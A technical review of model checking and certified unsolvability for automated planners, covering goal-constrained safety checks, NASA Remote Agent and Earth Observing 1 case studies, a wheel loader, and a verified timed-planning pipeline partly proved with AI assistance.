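To make a model checker look for such plans, let p be the condition that must hold in every state, and g the goal. A run that violates p and also reaches the goal satisfies F¬p ∧ Fg. The checker has to show that no such run exists, so the property it checks is the negation:

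p′ = ¬(F¬p ∧ Fg)
  ≡ ¬F¬p ∨ ¬Fg
  ≡ Gp ∨ ¬Fg
  ≡ Fg → Gp

The property p′ requires p to hold throughout any run that reaches the goal. This is still too strict, because it includes whatever happens after the goal, when the planner has already stopped. Shrinah and Eder therefore add ¬g to the guard of every transition in the model M, so that in the new model, M′, nothing can happen once the goal holds. Every plan of M that stops at the goal is also a run of M′, and the change adds no new runs. If M′ satisfies p′, all those plans are safe. Before running this check, they confirm that the goal is reachable, since otherwise p′ would be vacuously true.

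In UPPAAL, an observer automaton can record that a violation has occurred, and the query becomes `E<> Observer.bad and goal`. In a timed model, the block must also stop the clocks.

Shrinah and Eder also describe a version for planners. The planner keeps its original goal, and a PDDL 3 constraint requires p to fail at some point in the plan. If the planner searches exhaustively and finds no plan, every plan for the original goal is safe. This version doesn't block transitions after the goal is reached, so the planner can return a plan that reaches the goal, leaves it, violates p and then returns to the goal.

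Even the blocked version can report counterexamples that are invalid by Shrinah and Eder's definition. Suppose the rover model has two rocks, the rover may drive directly from one to the other, and the goal is to deliver one rock to the spacecraft. The rover can collect both rocks before returning, which may take 78 units, more than the battery limit. The goal first holds when the rover arrives, so M′ still allows this run and the checker reports it. The counterexample is invalid because collecting the second rock was unnecessary. The check can't miss a valid counterexample, though, because a plan without unnecessary steps never continues past the goal.

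### Four checks on a cave diver

Shrinah and Eder demonstrate the method on a model from the 2014 planning competition, which they simplified to one diver and changed to allow repeat dives. The diver explores a flooded cave carrying up to four oxygen tanks, and uses one for each swim between locations and one for each photograph. The diver can surface only at the entrance, L0. The goal is to photograph the next location, L1, and be out of the water at the end. The safety property is that whenever the diver is at an underwater location other than the entrance, the diver is holding a full tank or there is one at that location.

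They ran four checks, using Spin and a planner called MIPS-XXL with breadth-first search:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety property only | The diver prepares one tank, enters and swims to L1, with no oxygen left. |
| Property and the photograph as goal | With two tanks, the diver swims to L1 and takes the photograph, with no oxygen left. |
| Property and full goal, transitions not blocked (Spin only) | With four tanks, the diver takes the photograph, returns and surfaces, then dives again and swims to L1 on the last tank. |
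| Property and full goal, Spin's transitions blocked | Neither tool finds a counterexample. |

Shrinah and Eder dismiss the first three results as runs that no planner would produce for a legitimate goal. The third is harmless if the planner stops when the diver surfaces. But a planner whose goal was only the photograph could well return the plan in the second result, since it is the shortest way to get the picture. The model is the same in every check, so the diver's safety depends on someone remembering to include the return to the surface in every goal.

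The final result also depends on Shrinah and Eder's translation of the model from PDDL into Spin's language, which they did not verify. MIPS-XXL used the PDDL model and gave the same answer, which is some evidence that the translation did not change the result.

### What the restriction costs

Adding the goal might shorten the search, because the checker can ignore everything beyond the goal. Shrinah and Eder tested this by counting the states that each tool examined in two artificial models, where every variable can rise or fall by one at a time.

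The first model has four variables with values from 0 to 31, which gives about a million states. The goal is for one "critical" variable to reach 14. Shrinah and Eder placed the error at each of the critical variable's values from 1 to 31 in turn. When the error came before the goal, the goal-constrained search examined more states than the ordinary search, because it had to find a path from the error to the goal while the ordinary search could stop at the error. The difference shrank as the error moved closer to the goal. When the error lay beyond 14, the constrained search had to examine all the states up to the goal to confirm that no valid counterexample existed.

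The second model has five variables with values from 0 to 15, again about a million states, and no error. The goal ranged from 1 to 14. Spin examined fewer states with the goal constraint than without it, but the reduction was smaller when the goal was further away. This is consistent with the number of reachable states. If the critical variable starts at 0 and everything stops when it reaches 1, only 2 of its 16 values are reachable, or an eighth of the states. With the goal at 14, 15 of the 16 values are reachable.

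MIPS-XXL examined more states with the constraint than without it once the goal was more than three steps away. The tool turns the constraint into an automaton and adds that to the model, and the extra states soon outnumber those saved by stopping early. Both models tested are simple grids in which the critical variable must pass through every value in order, so these results are weak evidence of how much effort a real mission would require. They do show that the constraint does not reliably save effort. Its main benefit is that it leaves fewer irrelevant counterexamples to read.

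### One goal at a time

Shrinah and Eder acknowledge that a verdict applies only to one initial state and one goal, and only to planners that never add unnecessary steps. They consider the first limit acceptable because planners also work on one goal at a time, and they expect that engineers could check every goal in applications with only a few.

But a machine in operation often receives a new goal before it has returned to a safe starting point. Suppose that operators send the rover three goals, one after another, in the model with two rocks and an unrestricted direct return. If the rover takes the direct route, the checks give these results:

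| Goal | Time away at the start | Time away at the goal | Battery check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rock on board | 0 | 8 to 29 | holds |
| Second rock on board | 8 to 29 | 16 to 58 | holds |
| Rover at the spacecraft | 16 to 58 | 21 to 78 | fails |

The first two checks are correct, since no plan for either goal exceeds 60 units. By the time the third check fails, the rover may have been away for 58 units, and even the fastest drive home takes 5 more. An `A[]` query would have found the 78-unit trip before the rover left. A goal-constrained check would have found it too, but only if the operators had known from the start that they would want both rocks and had made bringing both home the goal.

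An interruption has a similar effect. If a fault or a new order stops a plan halfway, the next plan starts from the state the old one had reached. States that the first check excluded because they led away from the old goal may lie on the way to the new one. The run that filled the data buffer is an example, since an executive that schedules activities as they come, without waiting for a complete plan, could end up with the same full buffer.

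The two methods differ less as more goals are checked. If the goal is a full description of a reachable unsafe state, the shortest route to that state is a plan without unnecessary steps, because removing an unnecessary step would give a shorter route. The plan also violates the safety property, so it is a valid counterexample for that goal. Goal-constrained checks over every possible goal would therefore find every unsafe state that the `A[]` query finds. Restricting the check is safe only if the engineer can say which goals the planner will never receive.

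### All reachable states, or only those on plans?

There is a good argument for the restriction even if it saves the engineer no time. A model built on the maxim "physics, not advice" has to let a diver swim off with too little oxygen, because a real diver can. The query over all reachable states will therefore fail however good the model is. Removing the counterexample would mean adding a rule of conduct to the description of the cave, and a badly chosen rule can also block useful plans. The repairs that Pozanco and colleagues computed show how easily that happens.

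Even so, it makes sense to check all reachable states first. If that check passes, the result holds for every goal, every interruption and every planner that uses the model from the same initial state. If it fails, the engineer can check whether the counterexample lies on a plan for one of the mission's goals. If so, it is a fault to fix before launch. Otherwise, the engineer still has to explain why the machine will never reach the unsafe state, and "the planner would not choose it" is adequate only if the planner makes all the decisions and its plans run to completion.

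When the model has to allow dangerous actions, each planning problem can include the safety rule as an `always` constraint, which requires the planner to reject unsafe plans. Another program can also check every plan before the machine carries it out. *SafeInferCom* (2026), a monitor for robot task planning, uses a verifier that distinguishes plans that are unsafe, plans that are safe but miss the goal, and plans that are safe and achieve it. The verifier checks the plan the robot would actually follow, so it doesn't matter which planner produced it. But it checks only that plan, so in the two-rock mission it would approve the trip to the second rock, since the battery lasts until the rock is on board, and then reject the drive home, when the rover had no other way back.

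## What has model checking found in working planning systems, and how large a model can it handle?

Researchers have run model checkers on parts of several real planning systems, most of them built for spacecraft. The checks exposed faults, though not always in a planning model. In the preface to the *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) write that experience had shown that most errors were in the models, and that few tools could check the models. The best-known failure, however, was in an executive, the software that carries out plans.

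### The Remote Agent's planning model

The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 consisted mainly of a planner called HSTS, an executive, and a program called Livingstone. The executive was an ordinary program that ran several tasks at once. Livingstone diagnosed failures by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's components.

In 1998, Penix, Pecheur and Havelund translated a small HSTS planning model for an autonomous robot by hand into the languages of three model checkers, SMV, Spin and Murphi. They checked whether the model's constraints contradicted each other and whether they implied the properties that the modellers took for granted. Pecheur reports in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that the checks found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, and Spin and Murphi took about 30 seconds.

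Pecheur attributes part of this difference to how loosely planning models constrain a system. Many steps are possible in each state, and Spin and Murphi follow them one at a time. SMV works with whole sets of states, which it stores as compact logical conditions. For example, if ten lamps can each be on or off, the condition "lamp 1 is on" represents 512 states.

None of these tools has clocks, so the researchers left out the model's durations. NASA Ames then used UPPAAL, which does have clocks, in the work that the rover and rock example comes from.

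### Five errors in the executive, and a deadlock in flight

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used Spin a year earlier, in April and May 1997, to check the part of the executive that manages locks. A task that needs the camera on, for instance, locks that property so that no other task can turn the camera off. If the camera fails, a background process called the daemon has to detect this and stop every task that relies on the camera.

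The researchers checked two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and whenever a locked property fails, every task that depends on it must eventually stop. They found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and one merely made the program run some code twice.

The lock error arose from one such gap, and a narrow one. The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the release itself. If the daemon interrupted a task during the release, the task ended with the lock still in place. The developers said that testing would probably not have found the errors.

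The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By 7 o'clock the next morning, it had met 70% of the experiment's objectives, but then the team noticed that it had failed to carry out a command. The executive was stuck, while the rest of the spacecraft was healthy. Two of its tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could signal. In simplified form, the first task ran this loop:

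```
repeat forever:
    if count = event1.count then wait for event1
    count := event1.count
    signal event2
```

The counter records how often event 1 has happened, so that the task doesn't wait for something that has already occurred. The protection fails if the tasks take turns in an unlucky order:

1. The first task finds the two counts equal, so it decides to wait.
2. Before it starts waiting, the second task signals event 1. The counter rises, but the signal wakes nobody because no task is waiting yet.
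3. The second task finishes its round and waits for event 2.
4. The first task starts waiting for event 1, which has already happened.

The fix is to make the test and the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never produced the order of steps that caused the deadlock. The mission team found the cause the same day, and that Friday they ran a six-hour scenario that met the remaining objectives. They wrote a fix but chose not to send it to the spacecraft because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur.

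One of the five errors from 1997 had exactly this pattern. The daemon could miss a change that occurred after it decided to sleep but before it fell asleep. The 1997 check could not have prevented the deadlock, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. Checking the planning model could not have found it either, because that model contains no tasks or event counters.

After the flight, the NASA Ames group tried to find the fault over a weekend, without being told where it was. One team read the executive's source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team spent most of its time understanding those lines, then wrote a small Java model of the two tasks. A translator called Java PathFinder converted the model for Spin, which reported the deadlock. Spin confirmed what the human readers already suspected, as they had narrowed the search a great deal,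 partly because they recognised the pattern from 1997.

### Spin on spacecraft planning models

Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005), in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, applied Spin to the planner's input instead of the program that executes its plans. In this study of the four-block data buffer, Spin returned a run that used both emptying activities too early. Shrinah and Eder reject that run as a counterexample, but an engineer can still learn from it that no precondition in the model requires the buffer to contain data before an activity empties it.

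A tool called Map later automated this kind of translation for Aspen, a planner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Havelund, Groce and colleagues demonstrated it in *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (2008) on a rover that drills, stores its results in a buffer, and transmits them. They asked Spin for any run that ends with a transmission, and it returned one in which the rover transmitted before drilling, because the transmission activity did not check whether the buffer was full.

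They added that condition and searched again, and Spin found no run. The battery started at 75 units and had to stay at or above 10. Drilling used 70, transmitting used 30, and the single recharge added 25, so the full sequence would have left it at 0. Raising the initial charge to 85 made it possible to drill, recharge and then transmit. They also raised the battery's capacity from 100 to 110, although the charge never exceeds 85 in this plan. The same kind of search exposed both an overly permissive model and an overly restrictive one.

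The full-scale test used the planning model for Earth Observing 1, a satellite that photographs the ground, looks for changes such as floods and fires, and uses Aspen to plan follow-up pictures. The model has well over 100 activities and roughly 7,300 lines, which Map translated into about 4,000 lines of Promela, Spin's input language. Two imaging instruments share a data recorder, and the designers worried that one activity might read from it while another was writing to it.

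Spin examined up to 2.5 billion states and found no such clash, but it did not cover the whole state space. To save memory, the search used bit-state hashing, which marks each visited state with a few bits instead of storing it in full. Two different states can have the same mark, in which case the search skips one of them and everything reachable only through it. Havelund and colleagues describe the method as verifying the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but they don't estimate how much of the state space the search missed. It is better to treat the result as a very large test, still far larger than the usual method, in which engineers read about 100 plans generated by Aspen.

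Map also leaves out durations, real numbers and priorities. Dropping durations only adds possible orders of activities, so it cannot hide a clash between two activities. Leaving out real numbers and priorities needs separate justification. The model calls functions written in C++, which Map does not translate, so an engineer has to rewrite them by hand.

### A rule that was missing from the Mars Express model

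The Mars Express check exposed a bug in another part of a planning system, the program that optimises the plans. The planning model leaves the spacing of maintenance sessions to the solver. When Cesta and colleagues checked the planner's output, they found that the bug had led to plans that broke the spacing rule.

Even an exhaustive check of the planning model would have missed this bug. Cesta and colleagues found it by checking finished plans against the mission's requirements, including those the model leaves out. They fixed it by changing some of the optimiser's parameters. This gives fairly weak assurance that future plans will be correct, so there is good reason to keep checking each one.

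Cesta and colleagues ran performance tests on plans that covered 1 to 10 days and contained 45 to 335 tasks. UPPAAL was faster than NuSMV, which ran in a mode that looks for violations within a limited number of steps. They explain that UPPAAL builds the state graph as it searches and has built-in clocks, while NuSMV builds the graph in advance and must represent time with ordinary variables. NuSMV's predecessor, SMV, had easily outperformed its rivals on the robot model in 1998 tests that ignored time. The best tool therefore depends on whether the property needs clocks.

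A 10-day plan is much shorter than the three-month plans the planner must draw up. The tests show that UPPAAL could handle plans on the scale of the mission's weekly planning, but not how it would perform on a complete three-month plan.

### A wheel loader that meets an obstacle

In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Wheel Loader by Model Checking*, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues used UPPAAL to check an industrial prototype that carries rocks from a stone pile to a crusher. Their model covers the control system and its planning algorithms, and has 12 automata, 23 clocks and 61 C functions. The loader plans its route with A*, a standard search for the shortest path. If it meets an obstacle, it switches to a method that treats moving objects somewhat like magnets that repel each other.

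To make the model small enough to search, Gu and colleagues simplified it considerably:

- The quarry is a grid with coordinates from 0 to 15, and the loader moves only along the edges or diagonals of its cells.
- The loader has three speeds: 0, 1 and 2.
- Obstacle recognition is perfect within three cells, because the model reads the map instead of processing camera and laser data.
- The repelling forces are whole numbers and serve only to select the next grid point.
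- One obstacle moves, and it follows a fixed path.

In this model, the loader always reached the crusher and returned without a collision, making the round trip within its deadline of 2,200 time units. Gu and colleagues deliberately introduced two communication faults, and the loader switched to its safety mode within the required 20 time units for one and 15 for the other.

The guarantees failed once the obstacle could move freely. In one run, the loader and the obstacle moved back and forth along the same line forever. The forces between them acted only along that line, so nothing pushed the loader sideways. This is a livelock, in which the system keeps acting but makes no progress, and a deadlock query would not detect it. UPPAAL also found runs with a collision, and in another scenario the obstacle pushed the loader to the edge of the map.

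The livelock may partly result from the grid, because two vehicles line up exactly far more often on a grid than on open ground. But it also suggests a weakness in the avoidance method itself, and Gu and colleagues propose changing the method so that the loader steers behind the obstacle. The successful checks covered every run of the model, but the model allowed the obstacle only one path, so they covered little of what could happen with a freely moving obstacle.

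### What the checks cost

The cases differ so much in size and method that a direct comparison is only rough:

| Model | States examined | Search time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent executive, 1997 | 3,000 to 200,000 | 0.5 to 20 seconds | 12 person-weeks of abstraction and translation by hand |
| Livingstone model of a fuel plant | about 10⁵⁰ | under a minute | automatic translation |
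| Earth Observing 1, smaller search | 10 million, incomplete | 11.6 minutes | automatic translation, some functions rewritten by hand |
| Earth Observing 1, larger search | 2.5 billion, incomplete | 2.6 days | the same |
| Wheel loader | up to 590,326 | up to 37 seconds | automata and abstractions built by hand |

The fuel plant is a proposed system for making spacecraft propellant on Mars. Its model is for diagnosis, not planning, but it shows why the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. Visiting 10⁵⁰ states one at a time would take around 10³⁸ years at the speed of the larger search for Earth Observing 1, about 11,000 states per second. SMV could handle the model because it works with sets of states, and because every reachable state is at most three steps from the start. A planning model with far fewer states may be much harder to check if it has long sequences of dependent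 actions and several clocks.

With only a stationary obstacle on the wheel loader's map, UPPAAL explored 8,780 states to confirm that the loader never hit it. Adding one moving obstacle on a fixed path raised the number for the corresponding query to 125,941, about 14 times as many. A second vehicle with its own planner would presumably add far more, since UPPAAL would have to explore combinations of both vehicles' choices.

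Eight processors cut the larger search for Earth Observing 1 from 2.6 days to 8 hours, almost an eightfold gain. But adding three independent on/off variables to the model could cancel that gain, because each one can double the number of states.

Details that seem trivial can also enlarge the state space. In the model of the flight deadlock, the event counters could have risen forever, making the state space infinite, so the researchers made each counter return to 0 after reaching 2. This can cause a false alarm, because after exactly three new events the counter has the same value as before, and a task may wait when the real one would not. They later built a tool that replaces such counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the two counts are equal". Where the tool cannot determine a statement's new value, it allows both, so the resulting model over-approximates the program's behavior.

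Reducing the executive's roughly 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela took 12 person-weeks, spread over six calendar weeks, and verifying the result took about one more week. Pecheur puts the modelling at only 1.5 work-months, which is closer to the calendar time. The researchers did not prove that their simplifications preserved every error, so some may be missing from the model, but all the errors they found were also in the real code.

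Limiting the number of components carries a similar risk. As Pecheur points out, a property that holds for a system of four components may fail for one with five. Finding no errors in a small version is therefore weak evidence that a larger one has none, unless someone proves that the additional components make no difference.

Planning models need less of this preparation because they are already simplified. Pecheur expects direct translation to be enough for many of them, and the automatic translators for Earth Observing 1 and Mars Express partly support this. But Map had to leave out time and real numbers, and the Mars Express model itself lacked an important rule.

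Another way to keep the search small is to model only the robot's immediate surroundings. Chandler, Porr and colleagues, in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, built a small model-checking algorithm that plans several steps ahead to get around obstacles. It runs in real time on a real robot with a low-powered computer and needs no precomputed data. The model checker is itself the planner, so it does not independently check a separate planner.

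### Published successes and ordinary practice

These cases probably give too favourable a picture of model checking. Researchers choose which systems to check, and a team whose model is too large to search has little to publish. Papers tend to mention such failures only in passing, as when Pecheur notes that the first models of the Remote Agent's executive were too complex for Spin.

*Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) surveys the autonomy software that NASA has flown. Engineers relied mainly on testing and human reviews of designs and code. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods they used were static code analysers, which look for programming errors without running the program. These tools can find a faulty memory access, for example, but they don't determine whether a planning model allows an unsafe plan.

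The planner for NASA's Perseverance rover has about 56,000 lines of code and was designed to control most of the rover's activities, including when it sleeps and wakes. Its developers tested it on scenarios from about a year of the rover's operations and reviewed its design and code, but the only formal method they used was static analysis.

Earth Observing 1 had used its planner in orbit for about four years by the time the Spin study appeared. Its engineers had relied on extensive testing and on a safety review of more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the satellite. They also enforced safety rules separately in the planner, the executive, the basic flight software and the hardware, so one layer could catch another's errors. The planner remained in use until 2017.

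Chien thinks formal methods will become essential as autonomous systems grow too complex to test adequately, but gives several reasons why engineers seldom use them. Exhaustive searches are often too large, and spacecraft models are hard to represent because they combine geometry, continuous quantities and several time scales. Writing a formal specification takes a lot of work, and the specification may itself be wrong. Formal methods also require rare expertise. For example, world-class specialists did the analysis when NASA used Spin to look for timing errors in the Curiosity rover's software.

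## Can a verdict of "unreachable" itself be trusted?

An engineer can check a counterexample by replaying it on the planning model, but a verdict that no unsafe state is reachable provides nothing to replay. The engineer has to trust that the search skipped nothing, that the translation lost no plans, and that the computer ran the search and translation programs correctly.

This trust is sometimes misplaced. Wimmer's *Formalized Timed Automata* reports that the approximation step that keeps the search finite left a soundness problem in the tools that used it, which was discovered only years after the first model checkers. The flaw probably caused false alarms, since enlarging a zone cannot hide a reachable state, but it shows that an error in the theory can survive for years in working tools. Planners are no safer, and the first international competition for proving planning problems unsolvable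 had no way to check their claims. According to Röger's *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, a planner that falsely reported a problem unsolvable was disqualified from that whole group of problems, to discourage guessing.

### Evidence that no plan exists

A certifying algorithm returns evidence along with its answer, and a separate, simpler program checks the evidence. An unsolvability certificate is evidence of this kind that no plan reaches a given goal. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, define a basic form, a set S of states with three properties:

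1. S contains the initial state.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. Every action that is possible in a state of S leads to a state in S.

A plan would have to start inside S and end outside it, but no action leaves S. Every unsolvable problem has such a set, because the set of all its reachable states meets these conditions.

In the problem with the truck and the car, no plan takes the car to Madrid. One certificate is the set of states that satisfy this formula:

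```
   (car in Paris  and its tank is full)
or (car in Berlin and its tank is half full)
or (car in Rome   and its tank is empty)
```

The formula covers the initial state and excludes Madrid. Each drive the car can make leads from one line to the next, and in the last line the car has no fuel left. The truck's drives don't affect the car. Because the formula leaves out the truck, it covers 36 conceivable states, only nine of which are reachable. With twenty more trucks like the first, the problem would have over 31 billion reachable states, but the same three-line certificate would still work.

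Other problems have no short certificate of any known kind. If every unsolvable problem had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, unsolvability would be in the class NP. But deciding unsolvability is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding whether a plan exists, so NP and PSPACE would be equal, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. This is the reason for the exponential worst case that Wang and Abdulaziz describe.

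Eriksson and colleagues identify several kinds of formula for which the three checks take time polynomial in the size of the certificate. One is the binary decision diagram, which stores a condition as a graph of yes-or-no questions. But combining the sets from different search methods into one diagram can make the diagram exponentially larger. Röger therefore sketches a proof system in which each method keeps its own kind of formula and simple rules connect the results. For example, a state is useless for any plan if every action from it leads to a state already known to be useless.

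The program that checks certificates may itself have bugs. Nicodemus therefore set out to write a checker for a later version of this proof system in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove their programs correct (*Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, 2026).

### A list of zones as a certificate

These certificates are for classical planning, where actions take no time. Wimmer and von Mutius apply the same idea to models with clocks in *Towards Practical Verification of Reachability Checking for Timed Automata*. Their certificate is the list of locations and zones that the model checker explored. The certificate checker confirms that the list covers the initial state, that it contains no bad state, and that every step from a listed zone ends inside a listed zone.

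The five zones from the battery check on the one-rock rover form such a certificate. In the fourth, the rover is driving home with 8 ≤ b − c1 ≤ 29 and c1 ≤ 20, where b is the time since it left the spacecraft and c1 the time since it set off for home. It can arrive once c1 is at least 5, so b is between 13 and 49 on arrival. c1 then resets to zero, which puts the rover in the fifth zone, 13 ≤ b − c1 ≤ 49. If a faulty model checker had left out the fifth zone, this step would lead to a state outside the listed zones, and the certificate checker would reject the certificate.

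The certificate checker works regardless of how the model checker chose its zones. It can accept larger zones than necessary without a proof that the approximation method is correct in general. For instance, the first and fifth zones, both with the rover at the spacecraft, could be replaced by a single zone, b ≥ c1 and c1 ≤ 10. The battery rule doesn't apply there, and b returns to zero when the rover leaves, so the other checks still succeed. Each check involves only one zone and its successors, so several processors can share the work.

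Wimmer had earlier built Munta, a complete model checker for timed automata with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but it was too slow for realistic models. Certificates allow a fast program without such a proof to do the search. Wimmer and von Mutius certify only verdicts of "unreachable". They consider verdicts of "reachable" comparatively easy to certify, and less important because people rely on them only to find bugs.

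### From a planning problem to a certified verdict

Wang and Abdulaziz connect this certificate checker to planning with durations. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. A grounder replaces each action template with separate actions for specific objects.
2. An encoder turns the grounded problem into a network of timed automata.
3. The model checker TChecker searches the network for a run that reaches the goal location. If it finds none, it writes out the zones it explored.
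4. The certificate checker examines those zones against the network.

Wang and Abdulaziz proved the encoder correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step down to the axioms of logic. The certificate checker also has a correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL. TChecker has no such proof, but it doesn't need one because any certificate it produced for a wrong "unreachable" would fail the check.

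The main theorem is that if a planning problem has a valid plan, the network has a run that reaches the goal location. An "unreachable" verdict relies on the contrapositive, which is that if no run reaches the goal location, the problem has no valid plan. The converse is false, because the encoding allows some runs that match no valid plan. These extra runs may prevent the pipeline from certifying an unsolvable problem as unsolvable, but they cannot cause it to certify a solvable problem as unsolvable.

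The proof constructs the matching run for an arbitrary valid plan, one moment at a time. At each moment when actions start or end, it gives an order in which the automata can take their steps without blocking one another. It also shows that every variable stays within its declared range, which earlier informal proofs had omitted.

The automata block any step that would take a variable out of its range. Suppose the program that works out the ranges stopped too early and gave a stock of two spare fuses the range 1–2 instead of 0–2. The automata would then block the use of the last fuse, which would rule out any plan that needs both. TChecker would correctly find no run, and the certificate would pass. Only a proof that the encoder is correct can exclude this kind of error.

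### What still has to be trusted

A fault in any of the following parts could still produce a false verdict of "unsolvable":

| Trusted part | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| PDDL parser | misreads a condition or an effect |
| Grounder | leaves out an action that a plan needs |
| Isabelle's kernel | accepts an invalid proof |
| Code generator | produces a program that differs from the proved one |
| Compiler, runtime and hardware | execute the program incorrectly |

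Isabelle and the compiler have many other users, who would probably notice serious faults. The grounder deserves more suspicion. Listing every combination of objects is usually impractical, so grounders need complex methods to leave out irrelevant ones. If a grounder wrongly dropped the truck's drive from Rome to Paris, the rest of the pipeline could correctly certify that, in the problem it received, the truck can't reach Paris.

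Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues call this weakness a "trust gap" in *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026). They built a prototype grounder that closes it for problems written in first-order logic. The grounder records each rewriting step, and an independent program checks the record. Checking takes at most a small multiple of the grounding time. The prototype doesn't read PDDL, and Wang and Abdulaziz list a verified grounder as future work.

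The theorem also depends on its definition of a valid plan. Suppose two people in the cellar begin repairs at the same instant, and each takes one fuse from the shared stock. PDDL2.1 allows this because two subtractions give the same result in either order. Wang and Abdulaziz treat the two events as interfering and forbid them to coincide. If the repairs must begin together, Wang and Abdulaziz's pipeline can certify that no plan exists even though PDDL2.1 accepts one. An engineer should therefore compare the formal definition with the intended meaning of the model before relying on a certificate.

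### How many problems can the pipeline decide?

Wang and Abdulaziz tested the pipeline on 397 unsolvable problems and allowed 1,800 seconds and 48 GiB of memory for each. They compared it with two planners, OPTIC and a variant of TAMER called TAMER-CTP, and with the model checkers UPPAAL and nuXmv, which ran on translations that TAMER produced. None of these four returns a verified certificate. The table shows how many problems each method proved unsolvable:

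| Problems | Certified pipeline | UPPAAL | OPTIC | TAMER-CTP | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchCellar (9) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SYNC (8) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| PAINTER (12) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| MAJSP-1 (128) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 22 |
| MAJSP-2 (240) | 68 | 54 | 100 | 88 | 112 |
| **Total (397)** | **75** | **66** | **106** | **112** | **146** |

The pipeline's lead over UPPAAL comes entirely from MAJSP-2. On the other four groups, the pipeline solved 7 problems and UPPAAL solved 12. The two checkers also received different translations of the problems, so the comparison tests the translations as well as the checkers.

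In the MAJSP problems, robots carry pallets between locations, and their batteries limit how far they can travel. Methods that reason about numeric quantities do best. Before it began to search, OPTIC detected that 101 of these problems were unsolvable because no robot had enough charge to move. nuXmv searches for an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, much like the three-line formula about the car. TChecker and UPPAAL instead work through the possible combinations of actions. In MAJSP-1, the robots have more charge relative to the amount each move uses, so there are many more combinations to check.

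In SYNC, a robot must start several jobs within one period and finish them all within another, which is impossible because their lengths differ too much. A search has to consider every order in which the jobs can start and end. The goal in PAINTER requires two items to be partway through a treatment at the same time, which the model never allows. The number of states multiplies with each additional treatment.

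No method can solve MatchCellar, the dark cellar problem, once it has more than a few matches and fuses. Each match lasts for only two repairs, so m matches are too few for f fuses whenever 2m < f. A person sees this at once, but nuXmv has trouble finding the inequality. The search-based methods treat the fuses as distinct and try the repairs in every order.

Certificates in this group can also grow quickly. For the third problem, the certificate is less than 1 MB and the whole pipeline finishes in 0.55 seconds. For the fourth, the certificate is 835 MB and the pipeline takes 427 seconds, including 140 for TChecker's search. A more aggressive approximation in TChecker reduces the search to 14.4 seconds and the certificate to 242 MB, but the verified checker cannot yet accept certificates of that form.

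The pipeline reached no verdict on the other 322 problems. It ran out of time on 176 and out of memory on 135. On the remaining 11, TChecker could not work out the clock bounds it needed. The encoder used few resources, so the proof about the encoding adds almost nothing to the resources needed for a run. Those go to searching and to reading and checking the certificates.

### Proofs written by AI

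The implementation and its proofs total 43,200 lines of Isabelle, compared with about 17,500 for an earlier verified system for classical planning. Wang and Abdulaziz attribute 52% of these lines to people, 43% to AI and 5% to both together. People wrote most of the part that deals with true-or-false facts. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the work to numbers.

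Other work on planning certificates has relied on AI even more heavily. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that no plan costs less than a given amount, which can show that a plan has the lowest possible cost. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, used AI models to turn that paper into Isabelle proofs. Traytel guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the first part, up to the main soundness theorem, and Claude Fable 5 completed the rest with little further guidance.

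Isabelle checks every step of a proof, so it matters little who wrote it. But if the definitions were wrong, Isabelle would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In the numerical extension, AI wrote about 800 lines that define planning problems with numbers and their valid plans, so a reviewer should read those lines closely. The reviewer can rely on Isabelle to check the 5,800 lines that prove the theorem for numbers.

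Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any theorem can be proved from them. Traytel guards against this by giving, for each set of assumptions, a concrete example that satisfies all of them.

### Using the pipeline to check for unsafe states

Wang and Abdulaziz certify that goals are unreachable but do not discuss safety properties. The following method is an inference from their definitions, and they have not proposed or tested it.

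Making the unsafe condition the goal, as one would with an ordinary planner, can miss unsafe states that occur only while an action is running, because the encoding accepts a goal only when no action is running. Suppose the rover must never drive with its arm out, and the model has the facts `moving` and `arm-out`. The drive action makes `moving` true when it starts and false when it ends, so `moving` is always false when no action is running. With both facts as the goal, the pipeline could therefore certify that no plan exists even if the model lets the rover drive with its arm out on every trip.

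To catch an unsafe state in the middle of an action, the engineer can add a fact that records it. The fact `violated` starts out false, and only one new action can make it true:

```
(:durative-action record-violation
  :parameters ()
  :duration   (= ?duration 0)
  :condition  (and (at start (moving))
                   (at start (arm-out)))
  :effect     (at start (violated)))
```

The new goal is `violated`. Nothing makes this fact false again, so it is still true when the drive ends. If a valid plan passes through the unsafe state, inserting at that point the action that makes `violated` true gives a plan for the new goal. A certificate that no plan reaches the new goal therefore shows that no complete plan from the same initial state passes through the unsafe state, whatever its goal.

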